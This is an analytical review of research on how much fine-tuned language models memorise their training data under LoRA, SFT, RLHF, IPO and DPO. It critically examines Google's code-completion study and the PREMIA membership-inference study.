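One membership inference test uses only the tokens in a passage that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. It compares the log-probability of each correct token with its value in the pretrained model, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. Training on a passage tends to raise the probabilities of the correct tokens even where they remain too low for the model to choose them, so a high ratio suggests that the passage was in the fine-tuning data.

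Extraction studies have found less memorisation with LoRA than with standard fine-tuning. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying under LoRA in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA reduced memorisation in models of up to 70 billion parameters, in a setting where several organisations train a model without pooling their data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2025), in *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, ran an extraction attack on three models and two datasets, repeating each experiment three to five times. They found that methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, carried less risk than standard fine-tuning, though some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation.

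Hong and colleagues also found that weak differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise, stopped extraction with little loss of performance. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing from models trained this way either, but the loss of performance was much larger. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79 to 47 per cent.

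Some of LoRA's advantage may come from learning less. Hou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, although LoRA usually needs a higher one than full fine-tuning. On all four GPT-2 models, LoRA scored between 0.48 and 0.49 on the loss-based test, about the same as methods that freeze every weight and train only a prompt. That could mean LoRA learned the data without memorising it, or that it hardly changed the model. On Llama-2-7B, where LoRA did fit unseen text well, it scored 0.79.

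These scores are also harder to interpret because Hou and colleagues took members from each dataset's training set and non-members from its test set, and the two may differ in difficulty. On a dataset of sentences written from structured facts, the loss-based test gave LoRA a score of 0.85. Subtracting the pretrained model's loss, which corrects for texts that were easier from the start, lowered this to 0.67. On Wikipedia text, the same correction made almost no difference.

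How much LoRA memorises also depends on which layers it is applied to. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA add-ons to memorise random tokens. Those on the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, stored 1.5 times as much as equally large ones on the attention layers, which combine information across positions. On a pretrained Qwen model, they stored more than four times as much. A description of a memorisation experiment with LoRA is therefore incomplete unless it states which layers had add-ons.

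The ranking of fine-tuning methods by memorisation depends on how researchers match the models they compare. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared models that predicted unseen text equally well and found that training only the output layer caused the most memorisation, more than full fine-tuning. Hou and colleagues compared models after the same number of epochs and found that full fine-tuning caused the most. Researchers comparing SFT with DPO will also have to choose whether to match models by amount of training or by performance.

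### When detection and extraction disagree

The records that a membership test identifies most confidently are not necessarily the easiest to extract. Noor and colleagues measured how well membership scores separated the planted secrets that a model reproduced from those it didn't. Across models trained without differential privacy, a score based on the loss had an AUROC of 0.69, and a more elaborate membership test had an AUROC of only 0.54.

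A model can also leak secrets when a membership test scores poorly on average. On Gemma-3-1B, the elaborate test barely beat chance at telling members from non-members, with an AUROC of 0.51, yet the model reproduced 62 per cent of the secrets with fifty copies. Those secrets made up only a tenth of the members, so they had little effect on the average. Researchers need to run both membership and extraction tests on the same records and report results separately for each level of repetition.

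Later training can make earlier data harder to extract. The largest StarCoder2 model reproduced 55 per cent of a sample of its pretraining code before it was fine-tuned on other Java files, and 24 per cent afterwards. Szep and colleagues found a similar effect when they followed SFT with DPO, using the original hospital text as the rejected answer and a version with masked names as the chosen one. Llama 3.1 8B completed names from a first character 48 times before DPO and 3 times after. The test cannot distinguish a model that has lost the names from one that has learned to mask them, so a low extraction rate after DPO may mean that the model is suppressing what it memorised during SFT.

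### A signature that transfers between model families

Most membership tests use a hand-designed formula. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a classifier instead. Labelled examples are easy to produce because anyone who fine-tunes a model knows exactly which texts were in the training data. The team fine-tuned each of ten models on each of three text collections, giving 30 combinations.

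The detector is a small neural network that predicts from the whole sequence of tokens whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. Its input for each token is 154 numbers describing the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its pretrained version. These include both models' losses on the correct token, the difference between those losses, and the rank that each model gave to the other's most likely tokens. The tests used models and datasets that were not used to train the detector. The table gives averages over seven transformer models.

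| Membership test | AUROC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the fine-tuned model | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| Loss compared with the pretrained model | 0.76 | 5.6% |
| Ratio of rises to falls at wrongly predicted tokens | 0.89 | 23.0% |
| Learned classifier | 0.91 | 37.5% |

Although trained only on transformers, the classifier also worked on three models with different architectures, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.97. With the same total number of examples, training on 30 combinations instead of one raised the AUROC on new models from 0.80 to 0.86. Features comparing the two models mattered most in every family, which suggests that the signature is in how fine-tuning changes a model's predictions.

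Ilić and colleagues attribute the signature to the training objective, since all the models minimised the same loss. Their experiments show that it doesn't depend on the architecture, but they did not vary the objective and leave open whether the signature appears under RLHF or DPO. The classifier may not transfer to DPO unchanged, because it was trained on models in which training raises the probability of members, whereas DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a record. The same method could still work with a classifier trained on DPO models, using features from the chosen and rejected answers together.

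On preference data, the test would still need the pretrained model and its scores for every possible next token, which companies rarely provide for closed models. The test also performs worse on text that the pretrained model already predicts well, probably because fine-tuning then changes little. Its AUROC for Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text was 0.78. It could perform worse on preference answers that the developer's own model wrote for the same reason.

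### What a preference study has to match

In SFT, unlike in reinforcement learning, each record has one fixed target text, so a tester knows what to look for. To compare SFT with DPO, researchers can train one model by SFT on the chosen answers and another by DPO on the full records, then test both models on the chosen and rejected answers. The code-completion experiment by Pappu and colleagues includes an SFT arm.

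In SFT, the number of times a model is exposed to an example is the number of copies multiplied by the number of epochs. Outsiders can sometimes work this out for models with public training data, such as OLMo 2, from which researchers have extracted SFT examples. In a preference dataset, one answer may appear in several pairs and again in an earlier SFT stage, so the count has to include every appearance. In reinforcement learning, the number of times the policy trains on a prompt doesn't show how often it has produced a recorded answer, so researchers would have to search the policy's training samples for that answer.

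The loss on an example is a natural signal of whether it was in the SFT training data, because SFT trains the model to reduce that loss. For DPO, the corresponding signal is the change in the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Measuring that change from the original pretrained model, rather than from the model just before DPO, would mix in the effects of SFT. RLHF offers no such direct signal in the policy, so a tester must either look for an indirect change in the recorded answers' probabilities or examine the reward model.

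## Google's code-completion study: how often SFT, RLHF and IPO models reproduce their data

Pappu and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind put the same records into different stages of training and counted how often the finished model reproduced them. They first posted the study in June 2024 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. The first version covered only SFT and RLHF and named DPO as future work. The October 2024 revision added IPO, larger models and other datasets, but not DPO.

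RLHF models reproduced far fewer records than SFT models did. The difference is probably real, although the training settings exaggerate its size. The comparison with IPO is much less certain.

### The programs and the planted file paths

A code-completion model suggests code while a programmer types, using the code before and after a gap to fill it. The programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to reject it, so ordinary use produces preference data. Pappu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they first trained on another 14 billion tokens of public code.

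To get test records that no model had seen before, the team had a larger model, Gemini Ultra, write 6,554 Python programs. Each program carries out a cryptographic task, such as hashing a password, with a made-up library called `legitimate_crypto`. The team drew the tasks from a list of 163, so there are about 40 programs per task on average. They made sure that no two programs were identical, but many must be similar.

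In 2,992 of the programs, one line opens a file. The team replaced the file path in 1,489 of these with one that resembles personal data, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. They invented 100 paths and assigned them at random, so each appears in about 15 programs and nothing else in a program indicates which path it received. They labelled these programs as good and the other 1,503, which kept their original paths, as bad.

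For each of the remaining 3,562 programs, the team used a random line as the answer and the rest of the program as the prompt, and labelled the record as good. They call reproducing such a line "full example" memorisation, although the model is given the rest of the program and only has to produce one line.

Each of these labels applies to a single answer, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so these are not full preference records. The labels also follow a fixed rule, whereas human judgements vary.

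### Counting a copy

The tester gives the model the prompt, generates 64 tokens by greedy decoding and compares the output with the recorded answer. The edit distance described earlier, divided by the length of the longer string, works badly when the model keeps writing after it has finished the recorded line. Pappu and colleagues give an example in which the recorded line is:

`public_key.set_public_key_id("EC Public Key")`

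This line has 45 characters. The model's output is 250 characters long. It begins with the same line, then continues with code to sign and verify a message. Turning one string into the other takes 205 edits, so the normalised edit distance is 205/250 = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.1, the test would not count this output as memorised, even though it contains a perfect copy of the line.

The team therefore slides a window the length of the recorded line along the output, calculates the distance at every position and keeps the smallest. In the example, the first 45 characters match exactly, so the distance is 0. Without this correction, comparisons between methods would understate how much RLHF models memorise, because RLHF usually makes completions longer.

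The threshold of 0.1 allows up to four wrong characters in a line of 45. In one published example of a memorised record, the recorded line and the model's line differ by the three characters `.v2`, out of 62. The distance is about 0.05, so the record counts as memorised, but a model that had learned how programs usually use this library might have written the line without remembering that program. Another example is much stronger evidence of memorisation, because the recorded line contains the number 23293746182, which appears nowhere in the prompt, and the model reproduced all eleven digits.

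Two filters remove records that a model could easily complete without memorising them. One removes records with answers shorter than ten tokens. The other removes records whose prompt contains something close to the answer, with a sliding-window distance below 0.5. For instance, if a program calculates a hash on one line and repeats the same expression inside a print statement, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

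The last safeguard is the fixed control model, which in the main experiments is Gemini Nano-1 fine-tuned on 100,000 samples of public code and none of the synthetic programs.

The control model rules out answers that any competent code model would give, but it has never trained on a program that uses `legitimate_crypto`, while the SFT model has trained on thousands. If the SFT model completes a line correctly by generalising from similar programs, the test still counts that line as memorised. A control trained on half of the synthetic programs and tested on the other half would have separated generalisation from memorisation. The problem should inflate the SFT and IPO figures more than the RLHF figure, because an RLHF policy never trains directly on the recorded lines.

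The planted paths could avoid this problem, since a model can't work out a randomly assigned path from similar programs. A model that had learned the list of 100 paths but not where they belonged would pick the right one about once in 100 attempts. However, this holds only if a match had to be with the path in that particular record. Pappu and colleagues describe the test that way, but they report the SFT results as the share of completions in which the model reproduced "the PII-like file paths" (PII is personally identifiable information). If any of the 100 paths counted, a high rate could mean that the model had learned the list and not the individual records, though it would still be leaking text from its training data.

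### The same records in SFT and in the reward model

For the main comparison, the team trained one model on the synthetic programs by SFT. They trained a second model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on the same programs. The second model started from the control model, which had never trained on the programs, so it could not have memorised them during an earlier SFT stage. Its reinforcement learning stage included the programs' prompts but not their answers. The IPO results in the table come from different models, in Google's Gemma family.

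| Use of the synthetic programs | Model | Code lines reproduced | Planted paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The SFT model reproduced about 620 lines and the RLHF model about 30, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Pappu and colleagues attribute the difference to how little information the reward carries, which fits the estimate given earlier of roughly one bit per sampled answer.

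But the SFT model trained at an unusually high learning rate. Pappu and colleagues list 18 epochs at a rate between 0.005 and 0.01, compared with nine epochs at no more than 0.0001 for the control. The reinforcement-learning policy trained for about 11 epochs at 0.000003. Learning rates for SFT and reinforcement learning aren't directly comparable, but the control shows that SFT of the same model worked well at a rate at least 50 times lower. The control scored 71 per cent on a benchmark of filling in missing lines of code, and the heavily trained SFT model scored 51 per cent. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that scored so much lower, and a model trained with ordinary SFT may well have memorised less.

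The SFT memorisation rate differed between two models. For a different experiment, the team trained a second SFT model, using Gemini Nano-1, on the same synthetic programs, with the same number of epochs and range of learning rates, but mixed in a different sample of public code. It memorised 319 of about 3,500 lines, or 9 per cent, half the rate of the first model. The team doesn't comment on the difference. It could come from the data mixture, or the filters could have given the two percentages different denominators. Even the lower SFT rate is ten times the RLHF rate.

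The RLHF figure may be too low because all the code lines in these records had good labels, and no prompt had a competing answer with a bad label. A reward model can fit such data partly by learning to give a high score to any answer that follows a prompt about `legitimate_crypto`. A score that depends only on the prompt gives the policy nothing to learn from, because reinforcement learning rewards an answer for scoring better than expected for its prompt. With real preference pairs, the reward model has to distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, so its scores are more likely to depend on their wording.

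The team checked that the reward model had fitted its data. On the programs that open files, it scored the good records clearly higher than the bad ones, while a reward model that had not trained on these programs gave both groups similar scores. A reward model that had learned only the rule "a path with a person's name in it is good" would also score the good records higher, so this check doesn't show whether the reward model had memorised any particular record.

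It is also unclear how much the policy learned from the reward. Pappu and colleagues list two versions of it, with KL coefficients of 0.0005 and 0.25, but don't say which produced the 0.9 per cent. (The coefficient is the β in the reinforcement learning loss; the paper writes it as α.) The version listed at 0.0005 scored 71 per cent on the benchmark, like the model it started from, and the version listed at 0.25 scored 39 per cent. In the study's other experiments, stronger penalties preserved the benchmark score better, so the two labels may be swapped. If the 0.9 per cent came from a policy that had hardly changed during training, it would be weak evidence that reinforcement learning protects the reward data from memorisation.

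### The weak-penalty runs

A weak KL penalty should make the policy most likely to memorise the reward data. When Pappu and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.005, the policy collapsed and answered every prompt with `#`, which begins a comment in Python.

They suggest this happened because comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs they drew the answers from. All of those answers had good labels, so the reward model probably learned to score comments highly, and the policy found the shortest comment possible. Because a policy that writes only one character can't reproduce any recorded line, the run doesn't show how many code lines a policy would memorise if it followed the reward freely without collapsing.

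To avoid the problem with comments, Pappu and colleagues trained another reward model only on the programs that open files and kept the penalty coefficient at 0.005. This time the policy did not collapse. They list 177 epochs for it, far more than for any other model in the study, and found no clear case of memorisation. This is probably the study's best evidence that secrets don't easily pass from a reward model's training data to the policy, because the reward model gave the planted paths higher scores, the penalty was weak and the policy had many opportunities to memorise them.

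This is probably because the policy never wrote a planted path by chance. A path like `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX` combines a specific name with several arbitrary folders. A reward model that preferred any path containing a name could have led the policy towards personal-looking paths in general, but not necessarily towards the 100 in the data. The result may not apply to short or predictable answers, such as "Yes, one glass is fine," which a policy could easily write by chance.

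Pappu and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to use sensitive or proprietary data to train reward models. Their evidence supports this for long, arbitrary secrets when the risk is that the policy will copy them under greedy decoding. They did not measure whether the planted paths had become more probable under the policy without becoming its most likely output, or whether an outsider could tell which records the developer had used.

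### Prompts from the reinforcement learning stage

Prompts can be the most sensitive part of a record, as in the wedding example. Pappu and colleagues tested separately whether the policy memorises prompts. They ran reinforcement learning on the synthetic prompts with a reward model that had not been trained on the synthetic programs. They then took prompts of at least 100 tokens, gave the policy 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50.

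After 70 epochs at a KL coefficient of 0.005, the policy had memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of the prompts. Stronger KL penalties lowered this share further. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled memorisation after 14 epochs, but it remained below 0.5 per cent.

The policy may have memorised some prompts because its answers repeated parts of them, even though reinforcement learning trains it only to produce answers. Code often reuses variable names and function calls, so an answer can resemble part of its prompt. If that answer is rewarded, the policy can become more likely to write the same text again. Some of the matches may instead be false positives that the control missed. In ordinary conversation, answers that repeat the user's question could have the same effect, although the rate in this experiment was low even for code, where repetition is common.

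### Whether SFT memorisation survives reinforcement learning

The low rates above apply to records first used in reward model training or reinforcement learning. A model may already have memorised text during SFT, before reinforcement learning begins. Pappu and colleagues took the second SFT model, which had memorised 319 lines of code, and continued training it with reinforcement learning. The reward model's training data and the new prompts contained only public code, so nothing in this stage reinforced the synthetic programs. The team repeated the run at three strengths of the KL penalty.

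| KL coefficient | Completions that reproduce planted paths | Score on filling in missing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 51% |
| 0.5 (strong penalty) | 54.8% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 46.8% | 43% |
| 0.005 (weak penalty) | 12.6% | 22% |

The SFT model reproduces the planted paths, and a policy trained with a strong KL penalty will usually reproduce them too. The penalty preserves the paths indirectly, because the policy trained on other prompts. It keeps the policy's behaviour close to the SFT model's on those prompts, which limits how much the shared weights change.

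A weak penalty removed most of the planted paths from the output, but it would be a poor privacy measure. The same run lost more than half of its benchmark score. The policy seems to have become worse at completing code in general, which may be why it reproduced fewer of the paths. The test also used only greedy decoding, so repeated sampling could still easily have produced a path that was no longer the model's most likely output.

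For the code lines, by contrast, the strength of the penalty hardly changed how many the policy reproduced. Of the 319 lines that the SFT model had memorised, the policy still reproduced 43 to 47 per cent (roughly 137 to 150 lines) at all three penalties. With the weak penalty, the outputs that no longer matched were further from the recorded lines.

These figures fit poorly with the abstract, where Pappu and colleagues write that memorised examples will "in the majority of cases" remain memorised after RLHF, and with the introduction, where they call this "highly likely". In each of the three runs, most memorised code lines did not remain memorised. For planted paths, the claim holds at the two stronger penalties, where the rate after RLHF was at least 85 per cent of the original, but not at the weakest, where it was 23 per cent.

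Part of the disagreement between lines and paths may come from how the team measured them. The path figures are overall rates, so a path that the policy starts to reproduce can offset one that it stops reproducing. The line figures follow only the 319 lines that already matched before reinforcement learning, so this count cannot rise. It would drop even if reinforcement learning changed which lines the model reproduced but not how many. The total number of lines that each policy reproduced would have shown how much of the drop was a real loss.

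Many of the 319 lines were also probably borderline cases. At the strongest penalty, the policy's benchmark score and path rate were almost the same as before, yet more than half of the lines no longer matched. With greedy decoding, a small change in probability can break a match. The line with the eleven-digit number still matched.

A developer therefore can't rely on later RLHF to remove a model's memorisation of sensitive text in the SFT data. Reinforcement learning disrupts some of it, but the settings that best preserved the model's ability also best preserved its memorisation of the planted paths.

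### IPO reproduced code lines but hardly any planted paths

After IPO training on the synthetic programs, Gemma 2B reproduced 18.2 per cent of the code lines and Gemma 7B reproduced 19.5 per cent. Pappu and colleagues compare these figures with the 0.9 per cent for RLHF and conclude that learning directly from preferences carries a greater risk of reproducing training data. They advise developers to weigh that risk against the extra computation RLHF requires.

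It is plausible that IPO models reproduce more of their data than RLHF models, since IPO trains the policy on the recorded answers and RLHF does not. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the experiment changed the model as well as the training method. The RLHF figure is from Gemini Nano-1 and the IPO figures are from Gemma. The team reports no SFT or RLHF run on Gemma, and no IPO run on Gemini Nano-1. For the same reason, the similar rates for SFT (17.6 per cent) and IPO (18.2 per cent) don't show that the two methods memorise equally, and the rates could easily differ if both methods ran on the same model. The team's list of epochs, learning rates and penalties also leaves out the IPO models, so readers can't compare the training settings.

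The control for IPO was also weaker, because it was the pretrained Gemma model without any fine-tuning, whereas the control for SFT and RLHF had already learned to fill gaps in code. IPO could teach Gemma both the format of the task and the conventions of the invented library, and the test would count as memorised every line that Gemma could complete only after this training. The ideal control would have been a Gemma model given the same IPO training on other programs.

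The results for the two sizes of Gemma differ by only about 46 lines, with one reported result per model, so the comparison adds little to the evidence that larger models memorise more.

On the planted paths, IPO looks much more like RLHF than SFT. Both Gemma models trained with IPO reproduced only 0.6 per cent of the paths, while the SFT model reproduced 50 per cent and the RLHF model none. If IPO had the same effect as SFT on the chosen answers, these models should have reproduced many of the paths, especially since each one appeared in about 15 programs. The paths are the part of the data designed to resemble private information, so for this kind of information the study gives little support to the claim that direct preference training is more dangerous than RLHF.

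### Why IPO might have missed the paths

Pappu and colleagues don't explain the low figure, and the appendices don't give enough detail to settle it. IPO needs a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt, but the synthetic records have only one answer each. A diagram in the appendices shows IPO comparing a chosen answer with a rejected one, but the team doesn't say where the rejected answers came from. The code lines were all labelled as good, so someone must have added rejected answers for them.

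To train the reward model, the team made bad examples from public code by attaching a piece of one program to the prompt from another. They may have made the rejected answers for IPO the same way, in which case the model could often have preferred the chosen line simply because it fitted the surrounding code. For a program with a planted path, they might instead have used the original path as the rejected answer. The two answers would then have been nearly identical except for the path, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO tends to lower the probability of the chosen answer when the chosen and rejected answers are very similar.

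IPO's finite target is another possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on how the team built the pairs. With β at 0.1, the target is a gap of 5 nats between the two answers. In an invented example, a recorded line of code has a log-probability of −6 before training, because the rest of the program makes it fairly predictable. IPO can reach its target by raising this to −3 and lowering the rejected answer's log-probability by 2. If the line has 15 tokens, their average probability is now about 82 per cent, and greedy decoding will probably return the whole line.

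A planted path might start with a log-probability of −40, while an ordinary path in the same place has a log-probability of −15. Even if IPO reaches its target entirely by raising the planted path, it only gets to −35. The ordinary path is still almost 500 million times more likely, so greedy decoding won't return the planted one. SFT has no target at which it stops, so it can keep raising the planted path's probability.

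This would explain both IPO results, but the team didn't report the numbers needed to check it. A β of 0.01 would allow a gap of 50 nats, which could be enough to make the planted path the most likely answer. The explanation also implies that many of the code lines IPO "memorised" were already close to being the model's most likely output before IPO training. Log-probabilities from before and after training would show whether they were, and whether the planted paths had become more likely without appearing in the output.

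A simpler possibility is that the IPO models had too little training to learn arbitrary paths. The SFT model was trained for 18 epochs, or about 270 exposures to each planted path. Without the number of epochs for IPO, we can't tell whether the loss function or the amount of training caused the difference.

The study didn't test DPO, and its IPO results don't show whether DPO would reproduce more text or less. Pappu and colleagues chose IPO because earlier work had reported that it performed better, and their conclusions refer to direct preference learning in general. DPO has no finite target, so it could raise the probability of a planted path more than IPO would, but it also often lowers the probability of both answers.

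### Larger models and human preference data

The October 2024 revision repeated parts of the RLHF experiment on a larger scale. Pappu and colleagues replaced the 220-million-parameter reward model with Gemini Nano-1 and used the much larger Gemini Pro as the policy. Besides the synthetic programs, they used CodeXGLUE, a public collection of code-completion tasks. They also used two natural-language datasets: LIMA, a small set of prompts with carefully chosen answers, and Anthropic HH, which contains human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

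Gemini Pro memorised slightly more of its reinforcement learning prompts than Gemini Nano-1 did on the synthetic programs, CodeXGLUE and LIMA, but the rate stayed below 1 per cent on each. For the reward data, the team tested the synthetic programs, CodeXGLUE and Anthropic HH, cutting the last two to the size of the set of code lines. They found very few memorised records in any of them, but show these results only as scatter plots without percentages, so the results can't be compared with the original 0.9 per cent.

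The Gemini Pro run on the synthetic programs used the same set-up as the main experiment, but the other two tests of reward data gave the policy less opportunity to memorise. In the main experiment, the policy's RL training used the same prompts as the reward model's training, so the policy could have received a high score for writing the recorded answer to a prompt. The RL prompts came from LIMA in the Anthropic HH test and from a separate part of the dataset in the CodeXGLUE test. The policy could still have learned general preferences from the reward model, but its RL training never included the prompts whose recorded answers the team then tried to extract. These two results may not apply when a developer uses the same prompts for both stages.

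Anthropic HH is also public, and Gemini Pro's pretraining data may have included some of it. The control was Gemini Pro before fine-tuning, so any answer it could already reproduce would not have counted as memorised through RLHF. This rule is right for measuring what RLHF adds, but it can miss text that the finished model can recite.

Pappu and colleagues describe their conclusions as robust across datasets, tasks and model sizes. The replications support the conclusion that RLHF policies reproduce reward data and prompts at a low rate. But they include no SFT or IPO model trained on CodeXGLUE, LIMA or Anthropic HH, so the evidence for the ranking of the three methods still comes from one set of synthetic programs.

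## Membership inference on DPO and PPO models: the PREMIA study

A model may reveal that a record was in its training data even if it never reproduces the recorded answer. The Google study counted only copied text, so it could not detect this. Feng and colleagues at Amazon tested for it in DPO- and PPO-trained models, using a method they call PREMIA, short for preference data membership inference attack. They first posted the study in July 2024 and presented it at AISTATS 2025.

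On Stack Exchange questions and answers, the test separated DPO's training records from other records with an AUROC of about 0.93, but it performed close to chance on PPO models. On film reviews, it often failed even on DPO models. The Stack Exchange result for DPO is strong, but the comparisons with PPO and SFT are less reliable because the training settings differed between methods and the team doesn't say which records trained the reward model.

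### How PREMIA scores a record

To test a single answer, PREMIA divides the probability that the tested model gives the answer by the probability that a reference model gives it:

answer score = π(y) / π_ref(y)

A score of 20 means that the tested model is twenty times as likely as the reference model to write a given answer to a prompt, which counts as evidence that it trained on that answer. Feng and colleagues try two reference models, the original pretrained model and the SFT model from which preference training began. With the SFT model as the reference, the score measures only what DPO or PPO changed.

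To test a whole record, PREMIA subtracts the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's ratio:

record score = π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺) − π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)

The tester therefore needs the prompt, both answers and the label.

Subtracting raw ratios is an odd choice for a DPO model, because the DPO loss depends on the difference between their logarithms (the gap h from earlier). The two measures can rank records very differently, as three invented records show.

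| Record | Chosen answer's log-ratio | Rejected answer's log-ratio | PREMIA record score | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | +3 | −2 | 20.09 − 0.14 = 19.95 | 5 |
| Member B | −5 | −25 | 0.0067 − 0.00000000001 ≈ 0.0067 | 20 |
| Non-member | +0.1 | 0 | 1.105 − 1 = 0.105 | 0.1 |

Training changed member B the most. It increased the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected answer by 20 nats, a factor of almost 500 million in relative probability, yet PREMIA ranks B below a record that the model wasn't trained on. B's score is still positive, which correctly identifies the chosen answer, but a membership test ranks records by the size of the score. A ratio can't fall below zero, so when both answers have become much less likely, both ratios are close to zero and so is the difference between them.

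Likelihood displacement produces records like member B, so PREMIA may understate how detectable DPO's training data is. Most records in the Stack Exchange experiment probably weren't like this, since the test could hardly have reached 0.93 if they were. Using a difference of logs would avoid the problem and require the same information. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* introduces another membership test built for preference records, called LiRA-J.

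### The records and the training

The first dataset comes from Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a public collection of more than ten million pairs of answers to Stack Exchange questions. In each pair, users rated one answer above the other. A question can have up to ten pairs.

The second set uses IMDB film reviews, and the model's task is to write positive text. The paper that introduced DPO used pairs of this kind. According to its appendix, republished as HackerNoon's *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 for IMDb Sentiment Analysis*, a fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and an automatic sentiment classifier chose the better text in each of the six possible pairs per opening. Feng and colleagues may have used a different version of the data.

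The PREMIA study tested seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of OpenLLaMA (three and seven billion parameters) and Mistral-7B. Every model had the same LoRA settings, with the original weights compressed to four bits each. For Stack Exchange, all three training methods used the same 80,000 records.

| Method | What the model trained on | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts and chosen answers | 2 | 0.00008 |
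| DPO | Full records | 3 | 0.0005 |
| PPO | Prompts, with answers written by the policy | 4 | 0.000054 |

### DPO models revealed their Stack Exchange records

The next table gives the AUROC for whole records, with the SFT model as the reference.

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
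| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On Stack Exchange data, a tester given one record from DPO's training data and one from outside it could tell which was which about nine times in ten. The test also worked fairly well with only one of the two answers in a record. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.80 with only the chosen answer and 0.76 with only the rejected one.

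Older membership tests would have missed most of this. Feng and colleagues tried five. Two measure how well the model predicts a text, either overall or on its least likely tokens. The other three compare the model's predictions with the text's compressed size, with its predictions on a lowercase copy, or with the predictions of a small unrelated model. On the chosen Stack Exchange answers, these tests scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on the DPO-trained GPT-2 models, while PREMIA scored between 0.82 and 0.86. An auditor who used only a standard test might wrongly conclude that DPO leaves hardly any trace of its data. PREMIA does better because it measures what changed relative to a model already trained on the task.

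An outsider rarely has the exact SFT model that a developer started from, but a related model can work almost as well. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA-7B with a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA as the reference, the whole-record AUROC on Stack Exchange fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. When they tested the smaller model with the larger one as the reference, it fell from 0.93 to 0.86. The tester still needs the probabilities of complete answers, which is why Feng and colleagues call PREMIA an "optimistic" test. They leave closed models as an open problem.

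A DPO model can reveal a record in this way without copying it. The paper shows Mistral-7B's replies to two Stack Exchange questions next to the recorded answers. For a question about which grilling tools a beginner needs, the chosen answer is two sentences that list a spatula, tongs and two brushes. The DPO model covered the same subject in different words, with a long formatted list that runs from tongs to a grill light and a grill cover. Two examples can't establish how often the model copies, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure extraction.

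In the table that compares PREMIA with the older tests, several columns for a model labelled Mistral-7B-v0.3 contain identical figures, although they should report separate measurements. Most of that model's remaining PREMIA figures match those of OpenLLaMA-3B. This looks like a copying error, and those rows should not be used as evidence. The main result doesn't depend on these rows, because the whole-record results come from a different table and an earlier version of the paper gives Mistral-7B nearly the same score on Stack Exchange (0.935).

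The other oddity is that no score falls below 0.5. The final version's main table of PREMIA results has 42 scores for PPO models, most of them close to 0.5. If the test were no better than guessing, about half the scores should fall slightly below 0.5. DPO also tends to lower the probability of rejected answers, so a test that treats a high ratio as a sign of membership might well score below 0.5 on them. The scores would look like this if the team had decided, after seeing each test's results, whether a high or low ratio indicated membership. That would hardly matter for a score of 0.93, but a PPO score of 0.52 or 0.53 may then be pure chance.

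### Easy preferences are harder to trace

Membership inference barely worked on the larger DPO models trained on IMDB. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected reviews with over 90 per cent accuracy within the first fifth of an epoch, before it had seen most of its training records. It must therefore have been applying a general rule, presumably that the more positive text wins. Such a rule separates the two answers just as well in unseen records, so a tester has little basis for telling them from training records.

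The DPO gradient makes this effect stronger. These experiments set β to 0.4, so a gap of 10 nats gives a margin of 4 and reduces the factor that multiplies the gradient to about 4 per cent of its starting value. A record that fits the rule therefore barely changes the model when training reaches it. Ratings on Stack Exchange are much harder to predict from the text, so a model must learn more about individual records to fit them.

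If this explanation is right, people with unusual preferences may be the most exposed. A model could easily predict that a user would prefer the juice answer to the wedding question. If a user clicked on the champagne answer instead, no general rule would fit that record, and DPO would keep adjusting the model to fit it for longer. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared two datasets rather than easy and hard records within one. Researchers could test it by sorting the Stack Exchange records by how well a model trained without them predicts the users' choices.

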